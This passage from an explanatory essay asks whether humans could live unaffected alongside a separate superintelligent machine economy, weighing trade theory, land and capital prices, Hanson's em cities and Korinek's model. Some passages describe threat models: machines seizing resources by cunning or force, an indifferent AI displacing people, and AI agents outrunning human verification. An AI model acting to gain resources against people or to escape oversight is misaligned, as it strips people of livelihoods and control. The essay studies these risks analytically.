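# Can humans live largely unaffected alongside superintelligent machines in separate economic spheres?

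## What the claim says and which premises it needs

Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that machines far more capable than people would trade mostly with one another and leave most people living as they do now or better. The claim is about a possible future that nobody can observe, so checking it means checking its assumptions. Most of these belong to the economics of trade and wages, the physics of land and energy, or the study of power.

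In the world the claim describes, machines run mines, power stations and chip factories, many of them far from where people live, and sell each other goods that people have no use for. They produce far more than people do. Meanwhile, a farmer sells wheat to a miller, a nurse looks after the miller's mother for a wage, and a shopkeeper sells boots and soap to all of them. The nurse knows about the machines, but they do not affect her daily life. *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, an online essay that states the idea in its purest form, suggests that later generations might even feel that superintelligence "never happened". The economist Robin Hanson has described a different scenario, in which people live at the edge of a much faster machine economy.

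### Two economies and the traffic between them

Superintelligence means an AI system, or a population of them, that outperforms humans at practically every cognitive task. No such system existed in late 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents (AI programs that carry out many-step tasks) completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. AI systems are weaker at judgment. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). No AI system runs its own economy either, since people set the limits within which commercial agents work and approve some of their steps, according to Kiplinger's *The Promise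 and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses*.

A machine economy is production and exchange that AI systems and robots carry out, mainly with one another. The human economy is production and exchange that people carry out for people. Machine trade might look like an example in *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), in which one robot pays another to do a job nearby, and a third system with a wider view of the market sells the second robot information on whether the price is fair. No person takes part in these deals, but the robots may be working for human owners. In that case, the goods and profits end up with people, and the machines' trade is an intermediate step within the human economy.

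The essay *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes how an economy could come to run without people. A company that makes batteries replaces its inventor with an algorithm that optimizes battery designs, then its workers with robots, then its chief executive with a superintelligent business program. Each step raises profits. People are still involved as customers and shareholders, but then an algorithm takes over the shares too. If the customers are other companies of the same kind, machines make all the decisions, and the batteries and money pass only between machines. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the university's Darden School of Business that an economy "of the machines, by the machines and for the machines is possible".

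The two economies could be separated to different degrees. Under full separation, almost no trade, ownership or transfers run between them, so the farmer, the nurse and the shopkeeper have only what people can make. Under partial separation, people live mainly in their own economy but draw income, goods or knowledge from the machine economy. The shopkeeper might hold shares in a robot-run mine, and the nurse might give her patients a drug that machines discovered. An argument for one kind of separation may not support the other. Full separation protects people from a collapse in machine markets but gives them none of the wealth. If they get some of that wealth through partial separation, they have reason to worry about who controls the supply.

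Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, call this scale permeability, meaning the extent to which events inside a market of AI agents can influence the human economy and vice versa. They expect a vast and permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless people choose otherwise, though they allow that practical difficulties in human-AI dealings might create some unplanned separation. They think a fully sealed agent economy would be useless. That counts against the expectation that people will build full separation on purpose, because a market from which people receive nothing has no value to them. It counts for much less if the machines pursue goals of their own, since they would then have their own uses for what they make.

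Machines could still affect people even if the two economies were fully separate. Separation concerns trade, ownership and transfers, but two economies that exchange nothing can still share water, air and sunlight. A tannery, for example, can pollute the water of a village downstream without buying from the villagers or selling to them.

### Three meanings of "unaffected"

"Unaffected" covers at least three conditions. The weakest is that people survive. A stronger one is that their absolute living standard, meaning their food, shelter, heat, medicine and leisure, does not fall. A nurse whose pay buys as much as before meets this condition even if the machines become so rich that her share of the world's wealth shrinks to almost nothing. The third condition is self-government, which means that people keep the ability to shape the institutions and decisions that govern their lives. Losing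 that ability is called disempowerment.

A future can meet one of these conditions but fail another. Suppose machine firms buy up most of the world's diesel and fertilizer, so the farmer goes back to hand tools and her harvest shrinks by half. Everyone in the valley survives but is poorer. Or suppose machines keep people healthy, comfortable and entertained, and make every decision that matters. Living standards rise, but people no longer govern themselves. A pet dog, likewise, may eat better than its wild relatives but has no say in where it lives. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had this sort of life in mind when he said "I don't want to be a Labrador", as quoted in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

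People can also keep governing themselves and yet live worse than before. A town may keep its council, courts and elections, and use them to decide how to ration its last insulin after the factory that made it has closed. Measuring only the survivors can also mislead. If the poorest third of a population starves, the typical survivor may be richer than the typical person was before, and the survivors may run their affairs in complete freedom. A count of deaths therefore has to come before any measure of income.

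Defenders of separate economies argue for different outcomes. The philosopher Michael Huemer, in *In Praise of Job Destruction*, argues that people shut out of the wealth from robots could go on producing for each other. His argument is about livelihoods, so someone could accept it and still expect people to lose their say over the laws and institutions under which they trade.

The claim also depends on a baseline, which "as they do now" sets at today's living standard. If that standard would have doubled by 2080 without superintelligence, people who live in 2080 exactly as people do today would be no poorer than people are now, but they would have half the living standard they would otherwise have had. Today's level is the more lenient test, and it is the one the claim in its usual form has to pass.

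Income per head is the wrong measure of how most people fare, because a few very large incomes can pull it up while nearly everyone loses. Suppose ten villagers each earn $20,000 a year. One of them comes to own a fleet of robots and earns $2,000,000, while the other nine drop to $10,000. Average income rises to $209,000, but the median, the income of the person in the middle of the ranking, falls by half. Korinek forecasts a similar pattern worldwide, in which superintelligent entities grow far more productive and command a growing share of scarce resources while the vast majority of humans sink below what they need to live. The average misleads even more if machines own property themselves, because dividing total output by the number of people then counts income that no person receives.

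The median can also mislead, because it can stay the same while most people become worse off. If five people have incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the poorest person's income rises to 60 while the others each lose 10, the new incomes are 60, 10, 20, 30 and 40. The median is still 30, but four of the five people are worse off. When we can follow the same people over time, it is therefore better to check whether the median of their individual changes is a gain or a loss. We can't do this across generations, so there we have to compare medians. And since "most" means only more than half, the claim could be true of most people even if the outcome were a disaster for two in five.

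### The five premises

The argument that people could live on in this way needs five premises.

1. The machine economy would deal mostly with itself.
2. People could still make a living.
3. Machines would not take the resources that people live on.
4. People would not come to depend on machines in ways that undo their independence.
5. The boundary between the two economies would hold although one side is far stronger.

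The claim that machines would deal mostly with each other rests on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that one gives up by doing something. If a machine can earn $5 in a minute by selling boots to a shopkeeper and $5,000 by selling designs to another machine, each minute spent selling boots costs it $4,995 in lost income, so a machine that seeks income will not sell boots. But opportunity cost can also give machines a reason to trade with people. A machine with more valuable work to do might pay a person to do the rest. This is the idea behind comparative advantage, the ability to produce something at a lower opportunity cost than someone else, even if one is worse at producing everything. High opportunity costs therefore lead machines to stop doing low-value work, but not necessarily to separate from people. Whether machines hire people for that work depends on what it costs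 to deal with people and what else could do the job.

If the machines keep to themselves, people have to live on what they themselves produce and whatever reaches them from outside. The extreme case is autarky, in which a household, a country or the whole human economy supplies all its own needs without outside trade. Huemer's argument rests on this possibility. If a few owners kept all the robots and shared nothing, he asks, what would stop farmers from going back to picking fruit by hand and trading it for clothes that textile workers had made without robots?

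The opposing worry is that wages could fall below the subsistence wage, the lowest on which a worker can stay alive. The essay *on comparative advantage and agi* observes that no law of economics keeps the market wage above that level, or guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them. It gives the example of horses, which people still keep for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car. The two arguments do not quite address the same situation, because horses never owned their pasture, while Huemer's farmers can ignore what the machine economy would pay them as long as they still have orchards.

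That is why it matters so much whether machines would take the resources that people live on. Land is the standard example of a fixed factor, an input whose supply investment cannot expand, so more demand for land mainly raises its price. Higher prices could hurt people even if machines seized nothing. Suppose a machine firm offers ten times the usual rent for a wheat field on which it wants to put solar panels. A farmer who owns the field becomes rich, a farmer who rents it has to leave, and a nurse pays more for bread. Korinek's framework treats people and machines alike as buyers, because people consume food, machines absorb electricity, and both need these inputs to keep going. The danger does not require hostility, because an indifferent AI, one whose goals give no weight for or against human survival, would have no reason of its own to leave the field to the farmer.

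Dependence is a different problem, because it can grow out of trade that everybody wants. A hospital that buys cheap machine-made antibiotics is better off at first, but after thirty years nobody in the human economy may know how to make them. Ordinary trade also creates some dependence, but a country that imports its bananas is still independent. The premise fails only if people could not cope when the supply stopped, or if the supplier could threaten to stop it in order to dictate how they live.

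The claim also needs the boundary between the two spheres to hold. The farmer's title to her land is worth something today because courts and police enforce it, and because no neighbour is strong enough to ignore them. The premise is that something would similarly enforce the boundary between people and machines that could outproduce, outplan and outfight them. Altman and Greg Brockman would rather not rely on this. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which would narrow the gap in power. The separation argument assumes that the gap exists and that the boundary holds despite it.

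The premises are not all equally important. Survival depends mainly on people keeping their resources and on the boundary holding. A steady living standard also requires that people can make a living, and self-government requires that they avoid the wrong kind of dependence. A premise can also fail without harming people. If machines turned out to trade a good deal with people, the two economies would not be separate, but people might well gain from the exchange. If human work no longer earned a living, property or transfers from the machine economy could make up for it, but the separation would then be partial rather than full, and the premise about dependence would be less likely to hold.

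The full claim, though, requires all five premises to be true. A reader who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, and treats them as independent, should give all five together about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵). But the premises are not independent, and the truth of one can make another more or less likely. Machines that deal only with each other, in materials from asteroids, would have less use for wheat fields, which makes it more likely that people keep theirs. But such machines would also need nothing from people, so people would have nothing to offer or withhold and little means of defending a boundary.

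## Why a machine economy might separate from the human one

Machines would deal mostly with one another only if something steered them away from people as customers, suppliers and owners. *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* proposes several such forces, using terms from topology and astrophysics. It describes an economy as regions connected by flows, and a superintelligence as a "singularity" that pulls in resources, changes whatever passes through it and can eventually cut its link to the region it came from. The comparison with black holes is no reason to expect this, because firms and machines do not obey the equations that govern black holes. But the analogy expresses ordinary economic claims that we can check one at a time.

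### Speed, strange goods and distance

The author argues that machines would do business too fast for people to take part. Something like this has already happened in the stock market. Tomašev and colleagues describe high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, and the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that they attribute to automated trading. People can't trade at that speed, but the programs trade shares in ordinary companies with their owners' money, so people still collect the profits and bear the losses. A fast machine could also still serve slow customers, by posting a price and doing other work until they decide.

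The author also expects machines to want goods that people cannot understand, and gives these goods deliberately meaningless names such as "hyperwaffles". They would be as obscure to us as blockchain mining (running computers to earn cryptocurrency) would be to a medieval peasant. But the peasant would understand the problem if a mining company dammed his river for electricity. Similarly, machines that make hyperwaffles out of steel and power still compete with people for those resources.

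Machines already make some goods for each other. *Agentic Web* (2025) describes AI agents that produce datasets, workflows and descriptions of software tools for other agents, and predicts a "self-sustaining cycle" of production. But these goods may still serve people indirectly, as ball bearings do when they go into washing machines that households buy. For example, one agent might sell another a dataset that helps it book somebody's holiday. To find out whether the two economies have separated, we would have to trace the goods to their final users and check whether any are people.

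A better reason for machines to turn away from people is that people can use only so much. Each further effort to serve human markets earns less than the last, and once everyone has enough food, clothing and medicine, a machine economy that keeps growing has to find other uses for its output. That explains why most of its trade might not involve people, but not why all trade with them would end, since a small market can still be profitable.

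The author expects people to put up barriers as well, to keep their economic autonomy. This is hard because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, no single actor controls how permeable the boundary is. It depends on everybody's combined choices. If one country refuses machine-made goods and its neighbor buys them, people in the first country pay more and drive across the border to shop.

If all these forces worked anyway, machines would move to orbit, the deep ocean or the asteroids, and people would return to farming, crafts, art and looking after each other in a more local economy. After a few generations, the author argues, people would take this for granted and remember the transition as a brief chapter of history, so superintelligence might seem never to have happened. The author compares this to literacy, electricity and germ theory, which transformed human life but which people now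 rarely think about. But people still depend on all three. They forget about electricity because it is wired into their houses, and they notice within seconds when it stops. They could overlook a machine economy in the same way while relying on it for everything.

One commenter pointed out that value in this model flows into the machine economy and never comes back, so the machine economy would drain the human one rather than separate from it. The author granted that if machines wanted the same resources as people, the two would compete instead of separating. Another commenter asked why humans would survive while a young superintelligence was still working out what it needed. It might block out the sun for ten years to gain computing power, and only then learn to do without. The author agreed that the transition "would be extremely dangerous" and said that the model describes a possible end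 state, not the path to it. The author concluded that it would be best not to build superintelligence at all, but thought that somebody would almost certainly do so by accident.

*Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* also comes with three conditions, again from the comments, under which its author says the model fails:

- Machines run short of resources early on, before they have developed alternatives.
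- Some resource without a substitute exists only where people live.
- The machines' goals specifically require things that people value.

The author thinks all three unlikely, partly because space holds far more material than Earth. But the early shortage is hard to dismiss. The first superintelligence would presumably start in data centers on Earth, drawing on the same power grid as the nurse's hospital, and it could not use material from asteroids until it had built rockets to reach them.

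The author also suggests that machines might give people cures for disease or aging as a one-time gift, because this would take them almost no resources and would keep people from becoming desperate enough to interfere. The separation would then be only partial, and people who had stopped aging would almost certainly notice the change.

### What it costs to deal with people

A more careful argument for separation is based on transaction costs and doesn't require exotic goods. Transaction costs are what the two sides of a deal spend, apart from the price, on finding each other, agreeing on terms, checking the goods and enforcing the contract. Suppose a machine firm could analyze a soil sample for $20 and a farmer would pay up to $30 for the analysis. Before transaction costs, the trade is worth $10 to the two of them together. If arranging it costs $1, they have $9 to share and the deal goes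 ahead. If arranging it costs $12, because the firm has to explain the result, wait for answers and insure itself against a lawsuit, they would lose $2 between them whatever the price, so the deal wouldn't happen even though the firm has nothing against the farmer.

Machines could probably deal with each other far more cheaply than with people, by exchanging terms in a millisecond and checking each other's work automatically. That alone would not end their trade with people. If the soil analysis costs $8 to arrange, it still yields $2, so a firm with spare capacity will do it.

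When a machine has to choose between partners, trade shifts to other machines if they are cheaper to deal with. Suppose a machine needs a repair that is worth $10 more to it than the work costs, and a person and another machine could do the work equally well at the same cost. Dealing with the person costs $8 and dealing with the other machine costs $1, so the gain is $2 from hiring the person and $9 from hiring the machine. The person loses the job even though hiring her would have been worthwhile. If she could do the work for $8 less than the other machine, the gain from hiring her would rise to $10 and she would get the job back. Whether machines stop trading with people therefore depends on what human work would cost as well as on transaction costs.

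Joining a larger market also benefits everyone, because it can support more specialists. A village of two hundred people, for example, has too few patients for a full-time eye surgeon. This benefit gives machines a reason to stay connected to people while the machine economy is small, but the reason weakens as machines multiply. If machines make up 99.9 percent of the combined market, staying connected enlarges the machines' market by about 0.1 percent and the people's market a thousandfold, so people would have far more to lose from a separation.

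The difference in size also means the first premise could be true while people are still affected. For example, a machine economy might produce 1,000 a year and a human economy 10, with people selling 5 of their 10 to machines in exchange for machine goods. The machines would deal almost entirely with each other, since this trade would equal only half a percent of their output. But people would be selling half of everything they make to machines, so a slump in the machine markets could put half of them out of work.

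Dealing with people doesn't have to stay expensive either, because people can send machines to deal for them. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two AI assistants that try to book the same holiday apartment for their users. One assistant pays the other to give way, using a virtual currency that the second can spend on a later request. The agent renting out the apartment deals only with machines, and the only slow step left is between each user and her own assistant. Tomašev and colleagues also cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals. A nurse with a cheap assistant might therefore regularly lose out to people with better ones, though she would still be a customer.

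### Em cities and an economy without people

In Robin Hanson's scenario, people and machines live in different places. The machines are emulations, or "ems", which are computer models of particular human brains that think and feel like the people they came from. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview about his book *The Age of Em*, he expects ems to crowd into a few very dense cities and leave the rest of Earth to humans, "at least for a while".

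Hanson's reasons come from the economics of cities. In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), he puts the gain in productivity per person at 10 percent each time a city's population doubles. But congestion costs per person also rise, by 34 percent, which limits how big cities can grow. Ems avoid most of the congestion because they can travel down a communication line as data and meet in virtual rooms. If the 10 percent gain held for ten doublings, an em in a city a thousand times larger would be about 2.6 times as productive, so ems would have good reason to move there. Hanson's chapter *Infrastructure* adds that the heat, pressure, vibration and chemicals in an em city may be toxic to ordinary humans, in which case safety rules would keep them out of most of it.

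This argument for distance is firmer than the one about asteroids, and partly undermines it. A typical em in Hanson's scenario runs about 1,000 times as fast as a human. Light takes at least three minutes to reach Mars, which would feel like two days to the em, and a six-month flight would feel like 500 years. Fast machines therefore have a strong reason to stay near each other, which means staying on Earth if most of them start there. A machine could slow itself down for the journey, but it would fall behind those that stayed. *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* relies on both speed and migration, although faster machines have more reason not to migrate.

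The words "at least for a while" also matter, because Hanson thinks the em era may last only a year or two and that its economy might double every month or faster. Twenty-four monthly doublings multiply an economy by about 17 million. If its use of land grew in proportion, one square kilometer of em city would grow to about the size of Russia. Hanson's cities also grow upward and downward, so they would need much less land, but he accepts that raw materials and real estate on Earth would eventually run out.

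The separation in his scenario is only partial, because ownership still connects the two groups. Ems do the work, and people retire on the returns from their investments in the em economy. A great deal of money therefore passes between the two groups, and a crash in the em cities would hurt every retired person who lives on those returns.

Anton Korinek's machine economy has no geography at all. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, builds a model on his idea that machines, like people, buy what they need to keep going. Both groups also supply labor. Total output is

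Y = F(AʰLʰ, AᵐLᵐ, T),

where Lʰ and Lᵐ are the labor of humans and machines, Aʰ and Aᵐ are their productivities, and T is a fixed factor such as land or energy. Humans absorb part of the output and machines absorb the rest, so Xʰ + Xᵐ = Y. What each group absorbs determines whether its numbers grow or shrink.

Korinek then defines the absorption frontier, the set of combinations of human and machine populations that could last. Unproductive machines compete with people for resources, so more machines mean fewer people. More productive machines produce a surplus that can support more people than could live without them. The frontier also includes an economy with machines and no humans. If a thousand machines need 600 tons of parts a year for repairs and make 700, they can keep running without human customers.

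This answers the common objection that machines would have nobody to sell to if people had no money, but it does not show that machines would leave people alone. In Korinek's model, both groups draw on the same T, and their shares depend on who controls resources. Machines could gain resources legally, by being more productive or more patient than people, or illegally, through superior cunning or force. Korinek's machines might live near people and pay them nothing, whereas Hanson's ems live far away and pay people dividends.

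Property rights could also keep the peace without physically separating humans and machines. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarizes a "Libertarian Utopia" from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which property rights let humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences coexist peacefully. If superintelligences also hold those rights, machines would own property, a much bigger change than moving them to another city.

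### Who owns the machines and who buys from them

As long as people or their companies own the machines and buy what they make, there is one economy, and trade between machines is an intermediate step within it, however large that trade becomes. Tomašev and colleagues similarly consider a fully open agent market that emerges by accident equivalent to agents taking part in the existing human economy.

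The Darden School of Business reports that Korinek estimated the economy of artificially intelligent agents had grown at double-digit rates over the previous decade, while the human economy almost stagnated. But he counts firms like Google and Facebook among these agents. Both have human shareholders and earn most of their money from advertisements aimed at human shoppers, so the estimate shows one part of a single economy growing faster than the rest.

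Automation might eventually fund its own expansion. Edhan and Hellman (2026) model how this could happen in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*. Automation needs investment, which needs saving, and at first some of that saving comes out of wages. Automation that cuts wages too quickly can therefore leave too little saving to fund more automation. Edhan and Hellman use "breakaway" for the point at which saving from the income of capital and "artificial labour" (AI that does a worker's job) covers the whole cost of continuing to automate.

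Suppose that cost is $30 billion a year. Capital and artificial labor earn $80 billion, of which their owners save a quarter, or $20 billion. Workers earn $100 billion and save a tenth, or $10 billion, so their savings cover a third of the cost. Now suppose AI takes over more jobs, raising income from capital and artificial labor to $120 billion and cutting wages to $50 billion. Total income has dropped from $180 billion to $170 billion, but the owners now save $30 billion, enough to cover the full cost without the workers' savings. Edhan and Hellman show more generally that, in their model, further automation can strengthen breakaway even while it lowers output, if it shifts enough income away from workers to cover any extra investment it requires.

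But in this model, shareholders own the artificial labor and receive its income. They still do after breakaway, when the machines no longer depend on the nurse's savings.

For the machine economy to have no human shareholders either, machines would have to own property and spend the income on their own ends. Ownership is easier to imagine. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) gives the example of an automated newsletter that could run indefinitely without human oversight, using automatic payments and smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement by themselves). If its owner died without heirs, the money would pile up. The newsletter would still belong to the human economy, because its subscribers would be people. It would start to leave if it spent its profits on something no person had asked for, such as ever more computing power for itself. Korinek notes that a machine does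 not have to be conscious to absorb resources, so machines can "want things for themselves" in the relevant sense if their spending serves no human purpose.

If the machines own themselves, people no longer have a shareholder's claim on what the machines produce, and can benefit only through trade, gifts or enforceable taxes.

Owners might also lose control of their machines without any change in the law. In the scenario described in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), AI agents come to work faster than people can check them, and each company gains by using systems it cannot verify. Using AI to check AI gives false confidence, because both miss the same errors. The result is what the paper calls a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output is enormous but human control shrinks. Shareholders would still own everything and statistics would still show a single economy, but more and more of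 what the machines made would be of no use to anybody.

A few owners could instead cut their ties with everyone else. If machines supplied everything these owners wanted, the owners would need neither workers nor customers. To the nurse, this would look much like a separate machine economy, but the machines would be working for their human owners. Her prospects would depend on what the owners intended and whether a government could still tax them.

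By 2026, neither kind of break had happened. Subscribers and businesses paid for AI services, investors paid for data centers in the hope of a profit, and the companies that ran the models belonged to people. AI agents still relied on people to open bank accounts, sign contracts and process payments, and *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that such agents "remain tools rather than participants". The paper proposes that agents use blockchains, shared ledgers that computers maintain without a bank, to pay each other tiny sums directly. That would make trade between machines cheaper, but a person can own a blockchain account just as she can own a bank account. A clearer sign of separation would be machines earning and spending income that no person or company can withdraw.

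## Whether people could go on working and trading among themselves

Under full separation, people get nothing from the machine economy and have to live on what they make for each other. Michael Huemer thinks they could do that without becoming any poorer. He wrote *In Praise of Job Destruction* partly to answer the worry that a handful of people will get the new wealth from AI while everyone else starves, a worry he calls "very confused".

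### Huemer's argument

Suppose Elon Musk and Sam Altman owned all the robots and shared nothing. Huemer's argument then has four steps:

1. Everyone else still wants food, clothes and haircuts, and no robot supplies them.
2. The people who used to make these things can make them again with the methods they used before.
3. The robot owners have no way to stop them from trading with each other.
4. They can therefore produce and trade as much as before, so the robots have not made them poorer.

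Huemer also thinks the story of mass poverty contradicts itself. Robots can replace farm workers only if somebody buys the fruit the robots pick. Either ordinary people can afford that fruit, or the robot farms have no customers and the farmers can sell to their neighbors again.

Huemer also does not think that people would run out of customers. He relies on Say's Law, which holds that total supply in an economy equals total demand because people pay for goods with other goods, using money only as a go-between. A farmer who brings ten sacks of wheat to market can trade them for cloth and boots of equal value. Huemer grants that more recent economists have criticized the law because people sometimes hoard money and prices adjust slowly, which leaves goods unsold and workers idle. He considers such slumps small and short.

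Poor people can be each other's customers, but Say's Law doesn't determine how much they produce. If farmers and weavers made only a tenth of what they make now, supply would still equal demand, and they would be ten times poorer.

People could lose their work to robot owners even if they were too poor to buy anything from them. A robot owner who sells no fruit can still put a fruit picker out of work by buying the orchard and building a data center on it. He only needs to pay the orchard's owner more than the fruit was worth to her.

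Huemer's answer to a more extreme case has a similar weakness. He says it would be "amazing" if AI replaced every human job, because a complete lack of demand for labor would mean that machines had satisfied every desire that labor used to serve. But he defines demand as the ability and willingness to offer something of value in return. By that definition, a hungry family with nothing to offer has no demand for bread, so demand for farm work could disappear while people were still hungry.

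### What people would need to keep

People can "keep doing what we're currently doing", as Huemer puts it, only if they still have the resources they use now. A farmer today uses land, a tractor, diesel, fertilizer, seed and spare parts. *Four scenarios of job reducing AI*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a farmer without land, a tractor or seeds would not be very productive.

Huemer's "non-robot methods" could mean farming with a tractor or with a hoe, and much depends on which. He writes that more than 90 percent of people in the Middle Ages were farmers, whereas fewer than 5 percent are today, and that one modern farmer produces about as much as a hundred medieval ones. If people kept their tractors and fertilizer, a few of them could feed the rest and the nurse could go on nursing, but if they lost both, almost everyone would have to work in the fields, probably including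 the nurse.

People would also need to keep their skills and have enough other producers to work with. Farmers replaced by robots could go back to picking fruit soon afterward, but their grandchildren may not know how. Most producers also depend on others staying in business. Suppose twenty farms each bring 200 sacks of wheat a year to a mill, which has to grind 3,000 a year to cover its costs. If six of the farmers sell their land to a machine firm, the mill gets only 2,800 sacks and closes. The other fourteen still have their land and tractors, and nobody has stopped them from trading, but they have nowhere nearby to grind their wheat.

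Each of the six may have decided sensibly for his own family. Land and tractors belong to particular people and companies, and each can accept an outside offer alone, but Huemer writes of "the rest of us" as if everyone without robots would decide together.

People without robots might not stay without them for long, though, because the engineers among them would know that robots were possible and could try to build their own. This would help them more than going back to hand tools, but they would need chips and electricity, and they would have to bid against existing robot owners for both.

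### A landowner sells her field

A hypothetical valley has one landowner, twenty farmers and ten weavers. The farmers rent the landowner's field and grow 300 sacks of wheat a year. They pay her 60 sacks in rent, give the weavers 80 sacks for cloth and eat the remaining 160. Each farmer and each weaver eats eight sacks.

A machine firm now offers to buy the field for a data center. If the landowner invests the money, she will earn enough each year to buy 400 sacks of wheat from other valleys. The farmers can't match the offer because the whole harvest is only 300 sacks, so she sells to the firm.

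The landowner's income rises from 60 sacks to 400, while the farmers have no crop. The weavers still have their looms, but they have lost twenty customers, and the landowner won't buy enough coats to make up for them. She might hire some of the farmers as cooks and gardeners, but she doesn't have to, and she could pay them less than they need to live on. Nobody has stolen anything, broken a contract or stopped anybody from trading, and the valley's total income has gone up by a third.

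If the farmers had owned the field in equal shares, the sale would have made them richer. Each farmer's share of the harvest was worth 15 sacks, and each would now receive 20 without working the land. They would still want cloth, so the weavers would keep their customers. The danger therefore depends heavily on who owns the land when the machines arrive, and Huemer's example of farmers and textile workers doesn't include a landlord.

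### What trade theory guarantees

The valley as a whole gained enough from the sale to leave everyone better off. This follows from a standard result in economics. Samuelson (1939) argued in *The Gains from International Trade* that some trade is better for a country than none, in a carefully defined sense.

In the simplest case, a country acts like a single household. It makes and consumes 100 sacks of wheat and 50 bolts of cloth. Outsiders then offer to trade at $10 a sack and $30 a bolt. At those prices, its old output is worth $2,500. If it switches some workers from wheat to cloth and makes 40 sacks and 80 bolts instead, its output is worth $2,800. It can then buy everything it used to consume and have $300 left over.

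More generally, let yᵃ be the goods that the country made and consumed in isolation, y the goods that it makes once it can trade, and p the outside prices. Since it can always go on making yᵃ, it will only switch to a y that is worth at least as much:

p · y ≥ p · yᵃ.

Its income from trade is therefore always enough to buy what it used to consume. Even if it produces exactly what it did before, it may gain by swapping some of its goods for others it prefers.

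Samuelson's result assumes fixed amounts of land, labor and other productive factors. A country that sells its fields to pay for a feast gains from the trade but has fewer fields the next year. Samuelson also compares trade only with isolation. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2013) point out that the result for a single household does not show whether one trading situation is better than another. Suppose people sell songs to the machine economy for ten years, until machines learn to compose songs that other machines prefer. The people are then poorer than the year before, though no poorer than if they had never traded.

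When a country opens up to trade, some of its households usually lose while others gain. Class notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a household that owns a stock of a special metal, which sells at a high price until the country starts trading with another that has plenty of it. The household's income then falls, and it may end up worse off.

Lump-sum transfers, payments whose size does not depend on how people behave afterwards, can solve this problem. The winners pay each household whatever it needs to afford its old consumption at the new prices. In the valley, the farmers used to have 240 sacks a year after rent. If the landowner pays them 240 of her 400, they can eat and buy cloth as before, so the weavers lose nothing either. She keeps 160 sacks, 100 more than she used to collect in rent.

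The money in this example comes from the landowner, not the machines. So even if the machine economy gave nothing away, people could still protect each other by taxing those among them who did well from selling to it. The farmers would still eat without any help from Huemer's imagined robot owners, as long as the valley had a government able to collect the 240 sacks.

A government might not make such transfers, however. *Free Trade and the Distribution of Income*, a textbook chapter, calls them unworkable in practice because nobody could identify everyone who gains and loses. Dixit and Norman show in *The Gains from Free Trade* that taxes on goods can replace lump-sum transfers under the same conditions in which trade would benefit a single household. The government would use taxes and subsidies to keep the prices people face from becoming less favorable to them, so it wouldn't need to work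 out each family's loss.

That makes compensation easier to design but no more likely to happen. Glick and Lozada (2025) object that the usual case for free trade counts trade as a gain for society if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. They argue that trade often does workers serious and lasting harm. Samuelson himself became wary of how people used his result. In a later article, he put a "sic" after the word "proof" when he set out the familiar claim that economists have a "proof" that the winners gain more than enough to compensate the losers.

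The landowner's sale is efficient in the technical sense even if the starving farmers get no compensation, since nobody can help them without taking something from her. So trade theory is not enough to support Huemer's argument. It shows that the people outside the machine economy could all be as well off as before if they kept what they owned or divided up what they got for it, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular farmer would be.

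### Priced out of tools

People can lose the use of equipment in the same way as they lose land. Suppose a person can dig five potatoes a day with bare hands or 1,000 with a harvesting machine, while an AI system can dig 50,000 with the same machine. The machine's owner rents it to the highest bidder. The person could pay at most 995 potatoes a day, because at any higher rent he would do better with his hands. The AI could pay up to 50,000, but it only has to offer more than 995 to outbid him. He is then left with five potatoes a day, or perhaps 800 calories, which is less than half of what an adult needs.

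If AI produces more than people do with the same equipment in every task, owners who want the best return will stop lending equipment to people. *Four scenarios of job reducing AI* predicts that human control over capital will shrink for this reason, until people are left with tasks that take a lot of labor and hardly any equipment.

Accumulating capital has tended to raise wages and lower interest rates because, as the economist Trammell puts it in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, "hands grow more valuable when hammers are plentiful". But building more harvesting machines would not help workers in this way if a new copy of the AI were ready to run each one, since the machines would not need human workers. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* adds that AI workers may at first multiply much faster than physical equipment, in which case a shortage of equipment would hold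 back production and push down wages.

People would not always be priced out. If harvesting machines became so plentiful that the rent fell to 900 potatoes a day, a person could rent one and keep 100 of the potatoes they harvested each day. People might also use the equipment in some trades more productively than AI, or customers might insist on human work. Somebody who already owned a harvesting machine could live very well by renting it to the AI for thousands of potatoes a day. People who have only their labor are the ones in danger, so redistribution could protect them here too.

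This objection also depends on an open market in equipment. Under strict full separation, the AI could not rent a machine from a person, so the farmer would have to outbid only other farmers. Huemer could reply that the potato case doesn't apply to his scenario. But full separation would have to develop out of the present economy, in which many farmers rent their land, borrow to buy tractors and compete for both with anyone who has the money. By the time the two economies stopped trading, much of the equipment might already belong to the machine economy.

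### When savings go into robots

If savers stopped paying to replace equipment, people could also lose it without any outsider buying it. The worry that new machines might hurt workers in this way goes back two centuries. The economist David Ricardo dismissed it before the British Parliament in 1819 but had changed his mind by 1821, as Krugman (2026) recounts in *Technology, Capital and Skills*.

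In *Robots*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) work out a modern version. In their model, each person lives for two periods. The young work and save part of their wages, and the old live on their savings. Savers can put their money into ordinary machines, which need workers, or into robots, which produce goods without any. All equipment wears out after one period, so each generation chooses again between the two, based on which earns more.

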